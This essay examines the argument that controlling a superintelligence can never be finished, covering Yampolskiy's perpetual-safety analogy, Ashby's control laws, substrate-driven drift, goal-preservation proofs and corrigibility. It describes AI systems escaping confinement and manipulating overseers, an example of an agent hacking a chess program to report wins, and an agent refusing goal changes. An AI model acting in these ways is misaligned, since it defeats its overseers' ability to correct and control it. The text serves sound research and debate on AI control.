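# Can controlling a superintelligence ever be a finished problem? The infinite-regress argument and its critics

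## What the argument says

The infinite-regress argument about artificial intelligence is the claim that people can never finish the work of keeping a superintelligence under control. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. Such a system could build another, and that one another, and a safety measure that worked on an early member of the series might have no hold on a later one. The argument's best-known current proponent is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

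1. A superintelligence can build a further superintelligence, more capable than itself.
2. A method that controls the first system need not control the second.
3. The second system can build a third, the third a fourth, and premise 2 applies again at each step.
4. Therefore no method of control finishes the job.

"Finishing the job" here means finding a permanent solution, a measure that keeps every later system safe without new safety work by humans.

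### The terms

Definitions of superintelligence vary slightly. Brundage (2015), reviewing a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes it as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines it as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The control problem is the question of how the makers of a more capable system can ensure that it does not act against their interests. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty published definitions of this and related problems. Many concern how to build a single superintelligent agent that helps its creators and does not harm them. A few are broader. One requires an AI that does what its makers want and also builds its successors well. Another concerns how people can keep sufficient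 control "indefinitely", and a third covers every advanced AI anywhere, on the ground that a single escape would be enough. The regress argument is about these broader versions, which a laboratory could leave unsolved even if it solved the problem for one machine.

A successor here means any later system that an AI builds, trains or turns itself into. This includes both a new model that an AI trains from scratch and the new version that results when a program rewrites its own code. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves the means of improving AI, so each gain helps with the next. Yampolskiy concentrates on recursively self-improving superintelligence because he considers it the likely worst case, and he reasons that anyone who could control it could also handle the easier cases.

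### What the premises need

Premise 1 rests on an argument from Chalmers. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines. It can therefore design something more intelligent than the best machine that humans can design. Humans designed it, so it can design something more intelligent than itself, and whatever it designs can do the same.

Chalmers hedges this in two ways. He says that the sequence will follow "absent defeaters", his term for anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further ones, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. He also grants that if energy is finite, the process cannot continue without limit. "Infinite" in the argument's name is therefore loose, but this does not weaken the argument much, because a control method designed for the first system could fail well before the fortieth.

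The steps also do not have to be fast. The regress does not depend on the much stronger singularity hypothesis, which the philosopher David Thorstad describes as the view that the intelligence of artificial agents grows at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. Even if a new generation arrived only once every fifty years, people would still have to ask whether the old safety measures covered it.

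Premise 2 needs more care. From the fact that a method *need not* control the next system, it follows only that nobody may assume it does. The conclusion requires something stronger, namely that every method fails somewhere down the chain. With M standing for a method and n for a system's place in the chain:

- for every M there is some n such that M does not control system n.

A single method that covered the whole chain would refute this. And the statement, even if true, is compatible with another that sounds like its opposite:

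- for every n there is some M such that M controls system n.

In this case, each system has a method that can control it, perhaps a new one each time. Someone can fully accept the regress argument's conclusion and still expect every system in the chain to be controlled.

### Good's "last invention"

The statistician I. J. Good described the chain of ever better machines in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

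People who quote the passage often leave out the proviso. Chalmers ends his quotation just before it, and so does a Gizmodo article that says discussions of AI and the singularity rarely omit the passage.

If the regress argument is right, no one can meet Good's proviso permanently. His wording refers to one machine, the "it" that people are to keep under control. Suppose that the first ultraintelligent machine is docile and explains exactly how to control it. For it to be the last invention people need to make, either the same instructions must work on its successors, or each successor must also be docile and supply its own. Proponents of the regress argument hold that people can't count on either happening forever.

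Good's emphasis was different in 1959, when he wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. The difference matters because a machine might pass an aim on to the next one, while instructions for handling a particular machine may be useless on its successor.

### Three claims that run together

People who doubt that anyone can control superintelligence may mean any of the following:

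- **The first-machine claim:** humans cannot control the first superintelligence.
- **The successor claim:** no superintelligence can control its successor.
- **The guarantee claim:** no guarantee of safety lasts for ever.

Yampolskiy moves between the first-machine claim and the guarantee claim. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he made the first-machine claim when he said that if people build general superintelligence, they will not be able to control it. He made the guarantee claim in the same interview when he compared the search for control to a "perpetual safety machine" that must never fail even once. The interviewer Curt Jaimungal, in *We're Simulated. AI Is Conscious. And We Can't Win*, quotes as Yampolskiy's strongest belief that "you cannot indefinitely control something smarter than you", a claim that depends heavily on the word "indefinitely".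 *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that restates several speakers' arguments as numbered premises, gives his case two conclusions, that control is effectively unsolvable in the long run and that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee. These conclusions differ because a superintelligence could stay under control forever even if no one could have guaranteed that it would.

An example shows that each claim can be true while the others are false. A laboratory builds a superintelligence, Alpha, which can build a stronger one, Beta.

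Suppose Alpha escapes the laboratory's control on its first day, then builds Beta with a flawless proof that Beta and all its successors will obey Alpha. The first-machine claim is true. The successor claim is false because Alpha controls Beta. The guarantee claim is also false because a lasting guarantee exists, even though it does not help the people in the laboratory.

Suppose instead that the laboratory has Alpha fully under control, and that Alpha discovers that no superintelligence can control a stronger one. The laboratory forbids Alpha to build Beta and ensures that the ban can never lapse. In this case, only the successor claim is true.

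Or suppose the laboratory controls Alpha, Alpha controls Beta on the laboratory's behalf, and so on down the line. Each step needs new checks, and any of them might miss something, but none ever happens to. In this case, only the guarantee claim is true.

The conclusion of the regress argument is the guarantee claim, or something close to it. The argument does not use the first-machine claim. If control fails with Alpha, there is no need to bring in Beta, so the regress matters most to someone who thinks, or grants for the sake of discussion, that people might succeed the first time. Predicting disaster from the guarantee claim requires one more premise, that a single lapse in control could not be repaired. *Why They Disagree* rightly lists that premise separately.

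### Safe for whom

The Alpha that escapes its laboratory and then secures Beta has solved only its own control problem, because a successor can be safe for the system that made it without being safe for humans.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) considers the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to produce paperclips. To gather resources, it might activate a second AI that specialises in accumulating power. But the second AI could seize the paperclip AI's own resources. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same control problem that its human makers faced when they activated it, and Gans infers that under certain conditions it would leave the second AI switched off.

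The paperclip AI's decision not to build a successor protects its own interests. If it could make a perfectly loyal successor, it would have no reason to hold back, and the successor would keep making paperclips however much that harmed people. Conversely, a successor that closed the paperclip factories and returned their resources to humans would be safe for humans but catastrophic for its maker's goal.

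An AI's ability to control its successors benefits people only to the extent that the AI's own goals already include human interests. The definition in Yampolskiy's collection that requires an AI to build its successors "well" does not specify who should benefit.

### When a regress is vicious

An endless series can be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member and no last one, in which each member leads to or generates the next. The natural numbers are such a series. Zero is followed by one, one by two, and the rules of arithmetic ensure that each successor is a new number. Few people consider this regress a problem, and it is called benign, meaning harmless.

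A vicious regress is an endless series that prevents what it was meant to explain or achieve. In the encyclopedia's example, Anne has no sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna, who had none either and borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If the line of borrowers ends somewhere, however far back, Anne's bag came from the last person, who now has one bag fewer. If the line never ends, Anne has a bag that nobody has given up. Each loan explains how one person got the sugar, but nothing explains why there is any sugar in the line.

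This regress differs from harmless ones partly in the direction of dependence. Anne's sugar depends on the next person in the line, whose sugar depends on the next. A harmless series might begin with an object, followed by the set whose only member is that object, then the set whose only member is that set, and so on. This series is also endless, but everything in it depends on the first object, and even philosophers who reject the other kind of regress have not objected to it.

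A chain of AI systems can follow either pattern. If each system gets its safety from the one before, everything depends on a first system that people built and could examine. The chain can then be any length, provided that each system really does pass its safety to the next, as in a proof by induction. The problem looks worse if a system's safety depends on a verifier, meaning a person, program or AI that checks whether the system is safe, and the verifier itself needs checking. This is the same pattern as Anne's sugar. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), Yampolskiy calls this version an "infinite regress of verifiers", because the software that verifies a program is itself a program.

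Whether a regress is vicious also depends on what one wants from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Ricki Bliss's argument that an endless series of things, each of which owes its existence to the next, explains why any particular thing in it exists but not why anything exists at all. A similar distinction applies to controlling superintelligence. Someone who wants each system to be under control while it runs may accept an endless chain, as long as a method is found at every step. For someone who wants one measure to cover all the systems, the chain is vicious if each step requires a new measure.

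A proponent of the regress argument therefore has to show that the regress is vicious, not only that there is always a next machine. Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that regresses can be vicious for several sorts of reason, and that in some cases the judgement depends on weighing overall drawbacks and benefits. For superintelligence, the drawbacks would include endless safety work and the expected consequences of a single lapse. Huemer (2016) observes that controversy over regress arguments usually centres on whether the regress is vicious or benign, and the same question arises in all four main positions on superintelligence.

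Yampolskiy holds that the regress is vicious, meaning that people cannot keep control forever, and that they therefore should not build the first superintelligence. Some critics hold that one success can carry over to every successor, because a system might have an inherited property, meaning that any system with the property builds only successors that also have it. Others hold that the chain can be stopped, either by an authority that prevents further systems from arising or by AI systems that decline to build them. The remaining critics accept that the work never ends but deny that this is a defect. They see safety as a kind of upkeep, which people can do well for as long as there is something to look after.

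## The case that control is never finished

Yampolskiy models his phrase "perpetual safety machine" on the perpetual motion machine, which physics rules out. He used it on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 and again in September 2026 on The Great Simplification, where he said such a safeguard would have to work without a single failure, no matter how capable the AI became, how much it improved itself, who attacked or hacked it, or what data it later encountered.

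In 2024 he said that developers might do a good job with the next few of OpenAI's GPT models, but that the models would keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Defenders could keep up "for a while", he said, until the gap in intelligence became too wide and they had too much to defend. His position is hard to test because it concerns the whole chain of successors, so no number of safe generations could refute it.

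### Why he expects a slip

Software's record of failure is one reason to think control is never finished. Yampolskiy does not think that never failing is "a property of complex software systems", and says some colleagues find this too obvious to mention. Others tell him that AI will help people make AI safe when the time comes. Gans's point that an AI can face a control problem of its own, which Yampolskiy quotes in his 2020 paper, gives him a reply to them.

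Another reason is that nobody can test for a failure they can't foresee. Yampolskiy's example is a program that books flights. Its developers can list the likely mistakes, such as booking a departure after the traveller needs to arrive, and check for each one. A system that does original physics will produce results that nobody could have listed in advance.

Developers could instead confine the system and study what it does. Yampolskiy thinks this protects people only temporarily. A clever enough system could use its output to manipulate the people who read it or to look for a technical weakness. Confinement makes a system "safer, not safe", and a sufficiently capable system might escape during the very tests meant to decide whether to release it. He says that he predicted such escapes in 2012 and was proved right in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that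 hosts AI models. The break-in shows that confinement can fail with systems well short of superintelligence. But people discovered it and are still in control, so it is poor evidence that a failure of confinement must be irreversible.

He thinks a later slip would be final because the damage grows with the system's capability. Someone whose password is stolen can choose a new one, and today's AI systems can do only limited harm when they fail, but a system able to affect all of humanity could do harm on that scale. He also argues that nobody has ever produced a safe human being, since employees steal data and spouses cheat. A group can usually restrain one person because humans have roughly equal power, but it could not restrain something vastly more intelligent than all of its members.

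Jaimungal's programme notes for the June 2026 conversation with Yampolskiy give another reason, unrelated to bugs. Yampolskiy considers alignment, the task of giving an AI goals that match human values, under-defined as well as unsolved. In his view, people do not agree on values, could not write them down formally if they did, and could not enforce them on something smarter than themselves. If he is right, nobody can say what would count as finishing the job, even for the first machine.

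### The premises one by one

*Why They Disagree* breaks the 2024 version of his argument into eight premises, using several language models to extract them and sort them by type. The paper does not judge whether the premises are true, so "factual" means only that the speaker treats something as a fact. The last column below is an assessment of what each premise amounts to.

| Premise | Type in *Why They Disagree* | What it amounts to |
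|---|---|---|
| A perpetual motion machine is impossible. | Factual | Established physics |
| Controlling superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine. | Definitional | An analogy |
| AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and meet malicious people. | Forecast | A prediction, already partly true |
| An existential catastrophe allows no second try. | Factual | True of extinction by definition |
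| Guaranteed safety means the most complex software ever made, with no bugs for a century or more. | Causal | An equivalence that needs an argument |
| No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. | Factual, unstated | A claim about the historical record |
| Formal verification never reaches complete certainty. | Factual | A technical claim |
| A self-modifying system can always store code outside itself. | Causal | A technical claim |

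The first two premises make up the analogy with perpetual motion. Without them, the other six still support the conclusion that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, so rejecting the analogy is not enough to answer Yampolskiy. The researchers inferred the sixth premise from the rest of what he said in 2024. He came close to stating it in 2026, in his remark about complex software.

The fifth premise is weaker than it looks, because being free of bugs is not the same as being safe. Most software bugs are harmless, so a program can contain thousands of them and still be safe. A program can also do exactly what its specification requires and be lethal because the specification is wrong. Yampolskiy therefore needs the further claim that at least one bug in a superintelligence's safeguards would lead to catastrophe. This is more plausible for a superintelligence than for ordinary software, because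 a system that is looking for a way around its safeguards may find a flaw that no ordinary user would come across.

Formal verification, in the seventh premise, means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. One of Yampolskiy's doubts about it is the regress of verifiers. The eighth premise is about what such a proof would cover. Suppose that engineers prove a program safe, and that the program can write notes to a disk and later act on them. Its code might never change, while its behaviour comes to depend more and more on the notes. A proof could cover every possible note, or show that the program ignores all of them. But a program that ignored everything it read could not learn, and the systems that worry Yampolskiy learn all the time. The premise therefore makes a proof much harder to obtain, but does not show that one is impossible.

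*Why They Disagree* identifies the fourth premise, that a catastrophe allows no second try, as one of the deepest differences between Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks that people can manage the risks. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and he expects a large population of well-behaved AI systems to make failures recoverable. He also points out that earlier technological breakthroughs led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy answers that countermeasures come after failures, so this pattern doesn't help with a failure that leaves nobody to respond. Extinction would by definition be such a failure, but the claim that a lapse in control would lead to extinction is a forecast, so the label "factual" is misleading.

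### Is there a law against it?

Conservation of energy forbids perpetual motion in every possible design, so a physicist can reject a blueprint without finding the faulty part. A similar law against perpetual safety would let people reject every scheme for controlling superintelligence in the same way, but the analogy is only as strong as the case for such a law.

A bad record can be a good reason to give up, but the record of buggy software doesn't prove that software will always have bugs. Leonardo da Vinci was right when he mocked the seekers of perpetual motion in 1494, about 350 years before physicists formulated the conservation of energy. But people who wrongly thought flying machines were impossible also had centuries of failure to point to.

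The timing also differs. A machine that creates energy would violate conservation of energy from the moment it started, whereas a safeguard could work perfectly for a century before failing. A better comparison might be a wheel that is supposed to spin forever after a single push. Friction will stop it, but someone can keep it turning with an occasional push. On this version of the analogy, only a permanent solution is impossible.

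A better candidate for the missing law is the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Yampolskiy's 2020 paper includes in a long series of quotations from Ashby. The law gives the minimum number of different responses a controller needs. Suppose that D different disturbances can strike a system, that the controller has R different responses, and that no single response gives the same result for two different disturbances. Then there will be at least D/R different results, however well the controller chooses. To hold the result at a single safe value, the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. With ten disturbances and five responses, there will be at least two different results, and at most one of them can be the safe one.

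Ashby compared his law with the conservation of energy, which had also seemed at first to be "merely an obstruction" that ruled out things such as perpetual motion. Those who apply the law to superintelligence worry that the system could act in more ways than people have responses. Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which states that a controller that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it controls. He argues that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one.

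Neither result is as general as the conservation of energy. The law of requisite variety gives the figure D/R only if each disturbance needs its own response, and often one response deals with many. For example, cutting the power stops a machine whichever part has failed, provided the switch still works. Designers can also reduce D by building a system that has no inclination to do most of the harmful things it could do. The theorem concerns the best possible controller, so it need not apply to one that is merely good enough. Yampolskiy would not accept "good enough" here, since he writes that there is no such thing as partial safety with existential risks, but this is a judgement about the stakes that doesn't follow from Ashby's mathematics.

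Another of Ashby's results supports the argument more closely. A simple thermostat detects a cold draught only once the room has begun to cool. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would get no information about draughts and could not respond to them. Ashby concluded that a controller that gets information about disturbances only from its own errors can never be perfect. A lot of safety engineering works this way. Engineers fix whatever went wrong last time, which is useless if the first error is fatal.

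But a thermostat's errors are fractions of a degree, and it can keep correcting them for years without the pipes freezing. A better thermostat could also measure the temperature outside and turn up the heating before the room cooled. Ashby's result shows only that a controller that reacts only to errors can't be perfect. Such a controller could still avoid disasters if small failures gave enough warning of large ones. We don't know whether they would with a superintelligence, whereas we can reject a perpetual motion machine without answering any comparable question.

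### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy also has an argument that does not depend on successors or on time. His 2020 paper tries to show that no kind of control provides both safety and control with complete certainty. He describes four kinds, using a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- **Explicit control:** the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- **Implicit control:** the car stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
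- **Aligned control:** the car works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and stops at the next rest area.
- **Delegated control:** the car does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He considers a fifth, hybrid kind, in which human and machine merge, but he expects the human brain to become a bottleneck and eventually play no part in the merged system.

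Yampolskiy offers a paradox against explicit control. Someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it is disobeying, and if it disobeys, it is doing what the order said. Either way it has failed to follow an order, so control is incomplete. This is correct, but it proves very little about superintelligence. The voice assistant Siri, Yampolskiy's own example of explicit control, can't carry out a self-contradictory order either, and nobody would call it out of control for that reason. The paradox shows that no agent can obey every sentence that has the form of an order, and people can manage well without that ability.

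Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is more serious. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people might want very different things from present-day humanity. The AI would then be acting against the wishes of people alive today, who would not be in control and, in his view, would not be safe. Implicit and aligned control fall between the extremes, and he says that each trades some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

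The step from "not in control" to "not safe" is the doubtful one. Yampolskiy calls greater autonomy for the AI "synonymous" with less safety, which makes the step true by definition. Yet a patient under anaesthetic has handed over all control and may be much safer for it. Whether people could be in a similar position with a superintelligence depends on its goals, which most alignment work tries to influence. The argument does succeed against any promise of full human control and full safety at once, in every situation. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of the paper, Yampolskiy (2022) says his evidence indicates that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled", where "fully" is an important qualification.

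The 2020 paper also quotes a different proof, by another writer, that is closer to the idea that control is never finished. It concerns the global control problem, which covers every advanced AI anywhere. Suppose a laboratory builds an AI and proves it safe. Someone could then obtain a copy, remove the parts that make it safe, and distribute the altered program so widely that nobody can recall it. Or someone else could independently build an equally capable AI with no safeguards. In either case, the laboratory's success would not have solved the global problem.

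This version of the regress doesn't require machines that build other machines, because people supply the next system themselves. But it assumes that nobody can prevent the copying or distribution. Yampolskiy wants people to stop before that stage by permanently banning general superintelligence.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they put resources into solving it, but that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. He reported in 2020 that he could find no academic publication devoted to the question, although Rudnick (2019) had addressed it in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*.

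This is a reasonable complaint about priorities. Research funders who have spent millions looking for a solution could reasonably spend some money on finding out whether one exists. But the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. Most problems that people eventually solved once had no proof either way.

The 2020 paper quotes Yudkowsky's reply that calling a safe superintelligence impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, including ones nobody has thought of, and that a single counterexample would refute it. He also distinguishes between "impossible" in the sense of proved impossible from stated axioms and "impossible" in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky, who is not an optimist, says that he had only ever used the word in the second sense. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks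 that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of how hard it is, unless they produce a proof that it is impossible.

Yampolskiy says his paper aims to show impossibility in the first sense. Besides the paradox, he relies on impossibility results from other fields, reasoning that if control requires solving an unsolvable sub-problem, control is impossible too. The reasoning is valid, but for each result someone has to show that control really requires solving that sub-problem in full generality. Ashby's results don't meet this test without further assumptions. The paper presents much of its evidence as direct quotations, and Yampolskiy admits that this forces him to cherry-pick.

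Yudkowsky had earlier described what a real impossibility proof would have to show about the chain of successors. It could show that an AI can't copy or modify itself many times while keeping its decision-making stable, with a known and low limit on the total probability of failure. Or it could show that, as the AI's picture of the world changes, no such limit can be placed on the probability that it stops aiming at what its programmers intended. Yampolskiy quotes this passage, but the "Disobey!" paradox shows neither, because it involves no self-modification and no change in the AI's picture of the world.

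### Drift without intent

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research, makes a different type of argument, drawn largely from the work of Forrest Landry. Yampolskiy's examples mostly involve a system that gets around its safeguards. Ellen and Landry think humans would die out even if no AI ever tried to escape or wished anyone harm.

The argument begins with machinery that no longer needs people. It mines its materials, makes its chips, repairs its power stations and learns from experience. All its parts wear out, so it must keep making new ones. The new parts will vary, because the machinery keeps learning new code and changing its hardware. Some variants will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more parts like themselves, and those variants will become more common. Over time, the machinery drifts toward whatever keeps it running and reproducing, as a population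 of organisms does under natural selection.

Ellen calls this substrate-needs convergence and distinguishes it from instrumental convergence, the better-known idea that an AI with almost any goal will find it useful to acquire resources. Unlike instrumental convergence, the drift Ellen describes doesn't require an AI that plans, only parts that vary and get replaced.

The drift is dangerous to humans because machines and people need different conditions. Making silicon chips involves temperatures above 1,400 °C, and the finished chips run best in extreme cold, neither of which human bodies can tolerate. If the machinery gradually reshapes the planet to suit its production, the environment will eventually leave the narrow range in which people can live.

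An AI that wanted to protect people would have to notice the drift and correct it. Ellen divides this work into five steps. The AI must detect what is happening, model it, simulate the consequences, compare them with the outcome it wants, and act to correct the difference. Each step has limits. For example, sensors pick up only some of the machinery's effects, and the model leaves things out. Later steps can't recover what an earlier step misses. The AI could regulate temperature and pressure, which are easy to measure, but it would have no comparable control over the countless other conditions that its parts influence.

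The natural objection is that engineers already know how to stop unwanted drift. One physicist told Ellen and Landry that good enough error-correcting code would solve the whole problem. Computers copy files billions of times without noticeable change because they store extra information that lets them detect and repair damaged bits. If copying were perfect, there would be no variation for selection to act on.

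Ellen and Landry answer that, in practice, error correction works only on errors the system can detect. Most of the effects they have in mind are physical effects on the outside world, which no checksum covers. Error correction also restores a message to a known original, but a system that learns is supposed to change and has no such original. Someone would have to decide which changes count as errors, and that decision is a large part of the control problem.

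This is a good answer to the claim that error correction solves everything, but it does not establish that humans would die out. Ellen and Landry make a weaker claim, that nobody can soundly guarantee that the risk of extinction will stay below an acceptable level, and a much stronger one, that the probability of extinction approaches certainty over time. Incomplete control is enough to make the weaker claim plausible. The stronger claim also requires the uncorrected effects to add up in one direction, faster than an intelligent controller can counteract them.

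Ellen recognises that all control is incomplete, and he asks whether more control is possible than is necessary. Nobody has measured either amount for machinery of this kind. Selection can also work in the controller's favour. Farmers have never fully understood how a cow works, but for thousands of years they have decided which cows breed. An AI that chose which of its factories and programs to copy would have the same sort of influence over them, and it would also have designed them.

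## The case that one success carries over to every successor

An AI that decides which programs to copy can also decide those programs' goals. People who think control can be a finished problem base their argument on this. If the first superintelligence is safe and makes sure that whatever it builds is safe in the same way, its makers have to succeed only once.

### Safety by induction

The reasoning has the form of a mathematical induction. Let P be some property that makes a system safe.

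1. The first superintelligence has P.
2. Any system with P builds only successors with P.
3. Therefore every system in the chain has P.

The second premise is that a system with P passes it on to every successor it builds. The argument holds however intelligent the later systems are and however many successors each one builds. But P has to cover more than good behaviour. An AI that would never hurt anyone itself, but builds any machine a customer orders, may build lethal successors.

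The second premise is true by definition if P means "harmless, with only harmless descendants", because a system with this property builds only successors that also have it. But to establish the first premise, engineers would then have to know that the whole future line is harmless, which is what they set out to show. A useful P must be recognisable in the first system without foreseeing all the others, and there must be some reason why each system passes it on to its successors.

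The induction shows an error in the bare version of the regress argument. Each later system must also be safe, but that doesn't mean every method fails for some later system. Each domino in a row of a thousand needs a push to fall, but a person has to push only the first because each one pushes the next. Similarly, a method that people apply to the first AI can work on the thousandth indirectly, through the care each system takes in building the next.

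Yampolskiy also has reasons that don't depend on this error, such as software's record of failure, to expect control to fail somewhere in the chain of successors. These reasons count against the second premise and have to be weighed against the reasons for believing it.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

The main reason to think that one success carries over to every successor is that an agent judges a change of goals by the goals it has now. Suppose an AI wants to eradicate malaria, and someone offers to rewrite it to want to collect stamps instead. The rewritten AI would be content with its stamps, but the current AI cares about malaria and can foresee that the rewritten version would do nothing about the disease, so it refuses. It would avoid building a stamp-collecting successor for the same reason.

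The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost all systems will protect their utility functions in this way. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it. Bostrom calls the tendency goal-content integrity.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when the argument holds. At each step in their model, an agent acts and also chooses its next policy, the rule for picking its actions from then on. It tries to maximise its total utility over all future steps, with each step counting a little less than the one before.

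Their running example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives everything the top score. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. It types the command, because its future self will rate every situation as perfect.
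- An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present utility function but does not realise that the command would change how it plays. It is indifferent, so it may type the command by accident.
- A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, and it predicts what its modified self would do. It sees that it would stop trying to win, and leaves the command alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification is harmless for realistic agents. Any policy such an agent later adopts chooses actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the original policy would have chosen. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal by the original utility function. If it chose a next policy that would do worse in some situation that might arise, it would lower its own expected score, and so would not be optimal. The next policy must therefore be optimal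 too.

Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so is strictly better. Everitt and colleagues dropped that restriction, so their result also covers an agent that chooses arbitrarily between equally good options.

This is a real example of an inherited property, but it holds only under strict conditions. The agent must maximise its utility perfectly from the start and understand what each modification would do. Its utility function and beliefs must not depend on which modifications it has made. The theorem also guarantees only that the utility function is preserved, so the chess AI could keep its original goal of receiving rewards and still hack the chess program to report a win after every move.

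### When the agent is almost perfect

No real system maximises anything perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to examine what happens when the agent falls slightly short. In the paper, an agent is an ε-optimizer if its choices fall short of the best it could have done by at most a small amount, ε.

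This limit is less reassuring than it looks, because of the way the agent discounts the future. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A loss of size δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent looks ahead from the first step. A limit of ε at the start therefore permits a later loss of up to

- ε / γ^(t−1),

which grows exponentially until the agent has nothing left to lose. Suppose that γ is 0.99, that the agent can gain at most 1 unit of utility per step, and that ε is 0.01. The most it can expect from the whole future is then 100. At step 100 the permitted loss is about 0.027, at step 460 it is about 1, and by step 918 it is the full 100. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9, which cares less about the future, could lose everything by step 67. In each case, the agent makes a small mistake by its own present standards when it accepts a future self that will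 do badly much later.

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the world, or the wrong discount factor. Such an agent's losses don't grow over time, because it never chooses a successor that it judges to be worse. With the figures above, an agent whose utility function is never off by more than 0.01 loses at most 2 out of 100, no matter how often it rewrites itself. But a loss that doesn't grow can still be large. In the worst case, the same agent could lose about half of the 100, or more, if its beliefs were off by 0.01 at each step.

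The induction therefore works for a perfect optimiser with this goal but can fail for a nearly perfect one. Since people will only ever build nearly perfect optimisers, this is a serious problem for a permanent solution based on goal preservation alone. But the formula describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human operator can correct it.

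### When each system is smarter than the last

The models describe perfect maximisers, which can't build anything better at maximising than themselves, but the regress argument concerns successors that surpass their makers. Chalmers, whose argument supports the regress's first premise, thinks values might pass along a sequence of such successors too. People who value scientific progress have reason to build an AI that values it. That AI has the same reason to build successors that value it, and so on up to systems far beyond human intelligence.

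He doesn't consider this a guarantee. An AI that wants its successors to share its values may want other things more. In a crisis, saving the world might require it to build a powerful successor before it has time to get the values right. And even if every system tries to pass its values on, building something more intelligent can have consequences that its builder didn't foresee.

A value missing from the first system could be as dangerous as a wrong one. Chalmers argues that if a powerful AI values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, people can't expect to survive in the long run. Such a system could pass its values on to its successors flawlessly and people would still be in danger.

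The induction also depends on how intelligence relates to values. On a view Chalmers associates with David Hume, a system can have any level of intelligence and any values, so greater intelligence gives a successor no reason to drop its predecessor's values. On a view he associates with Immanuel Kant, some values are more rational than others, so a sufficiently intelligent successor might reject as irrational the values it was meant to keep. This would break the induction, though perhaps to everyone's benefit, since Kant also held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain.

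Yudkowsky proposed building an AI with a proof that its values are benign and that every later generation of its successors will share them. Chalmers considers this an ideal to aim for, but thinks it optimistic to expect such a proof for the first superintelligence. Löb's theorem is also an obstacle to proofs about successors. Without a proof, Chalmers suggests making as sure as possible that the first generation shares human values, then leaving those systems to work out how best to pass them on.

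### A basin of attraction

The writers discussed so far want the first system to pass on its own values. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, proposes that it should instead pass on a willingness to be corrected. He includes inheritance in his definition of a corrigible AI, which helps people find and fix the mistakes they made in building it, keeps them informed, leaves them in effective control, and makes sure that their AI systems continue to do all this.

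Most agents prefer successors that share their own preferences. If their makers got those preferences slightly wrong, the error persists, and it can get worse if later systems copy the preferences badly. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its *overseer's* preferences. Even a rough understanding of those preferences is enough for it to know that the overseer would want it to understand them better, so it helps to improve that understanding.

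Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning a wide region of starting points that all lead to the same place. People would only have to get close enough to human values for the system's own efforts to close the remaining gap. He compares a chain of AI systems to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than crossing a balance beam, where any wobble could end in a fall.

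Suppose, for illustration, that each generation adds one unit of error to whatever it inherits. With no correction, the hundredth generation has a hundred units of error. If each generation first removes half of the error it inherits, the total never reaches two units, however long the chain. By contrast, in the worst case described by Tětek and colleagues, the permitted loss grew by about one per cent at each step and nothing reduced it.

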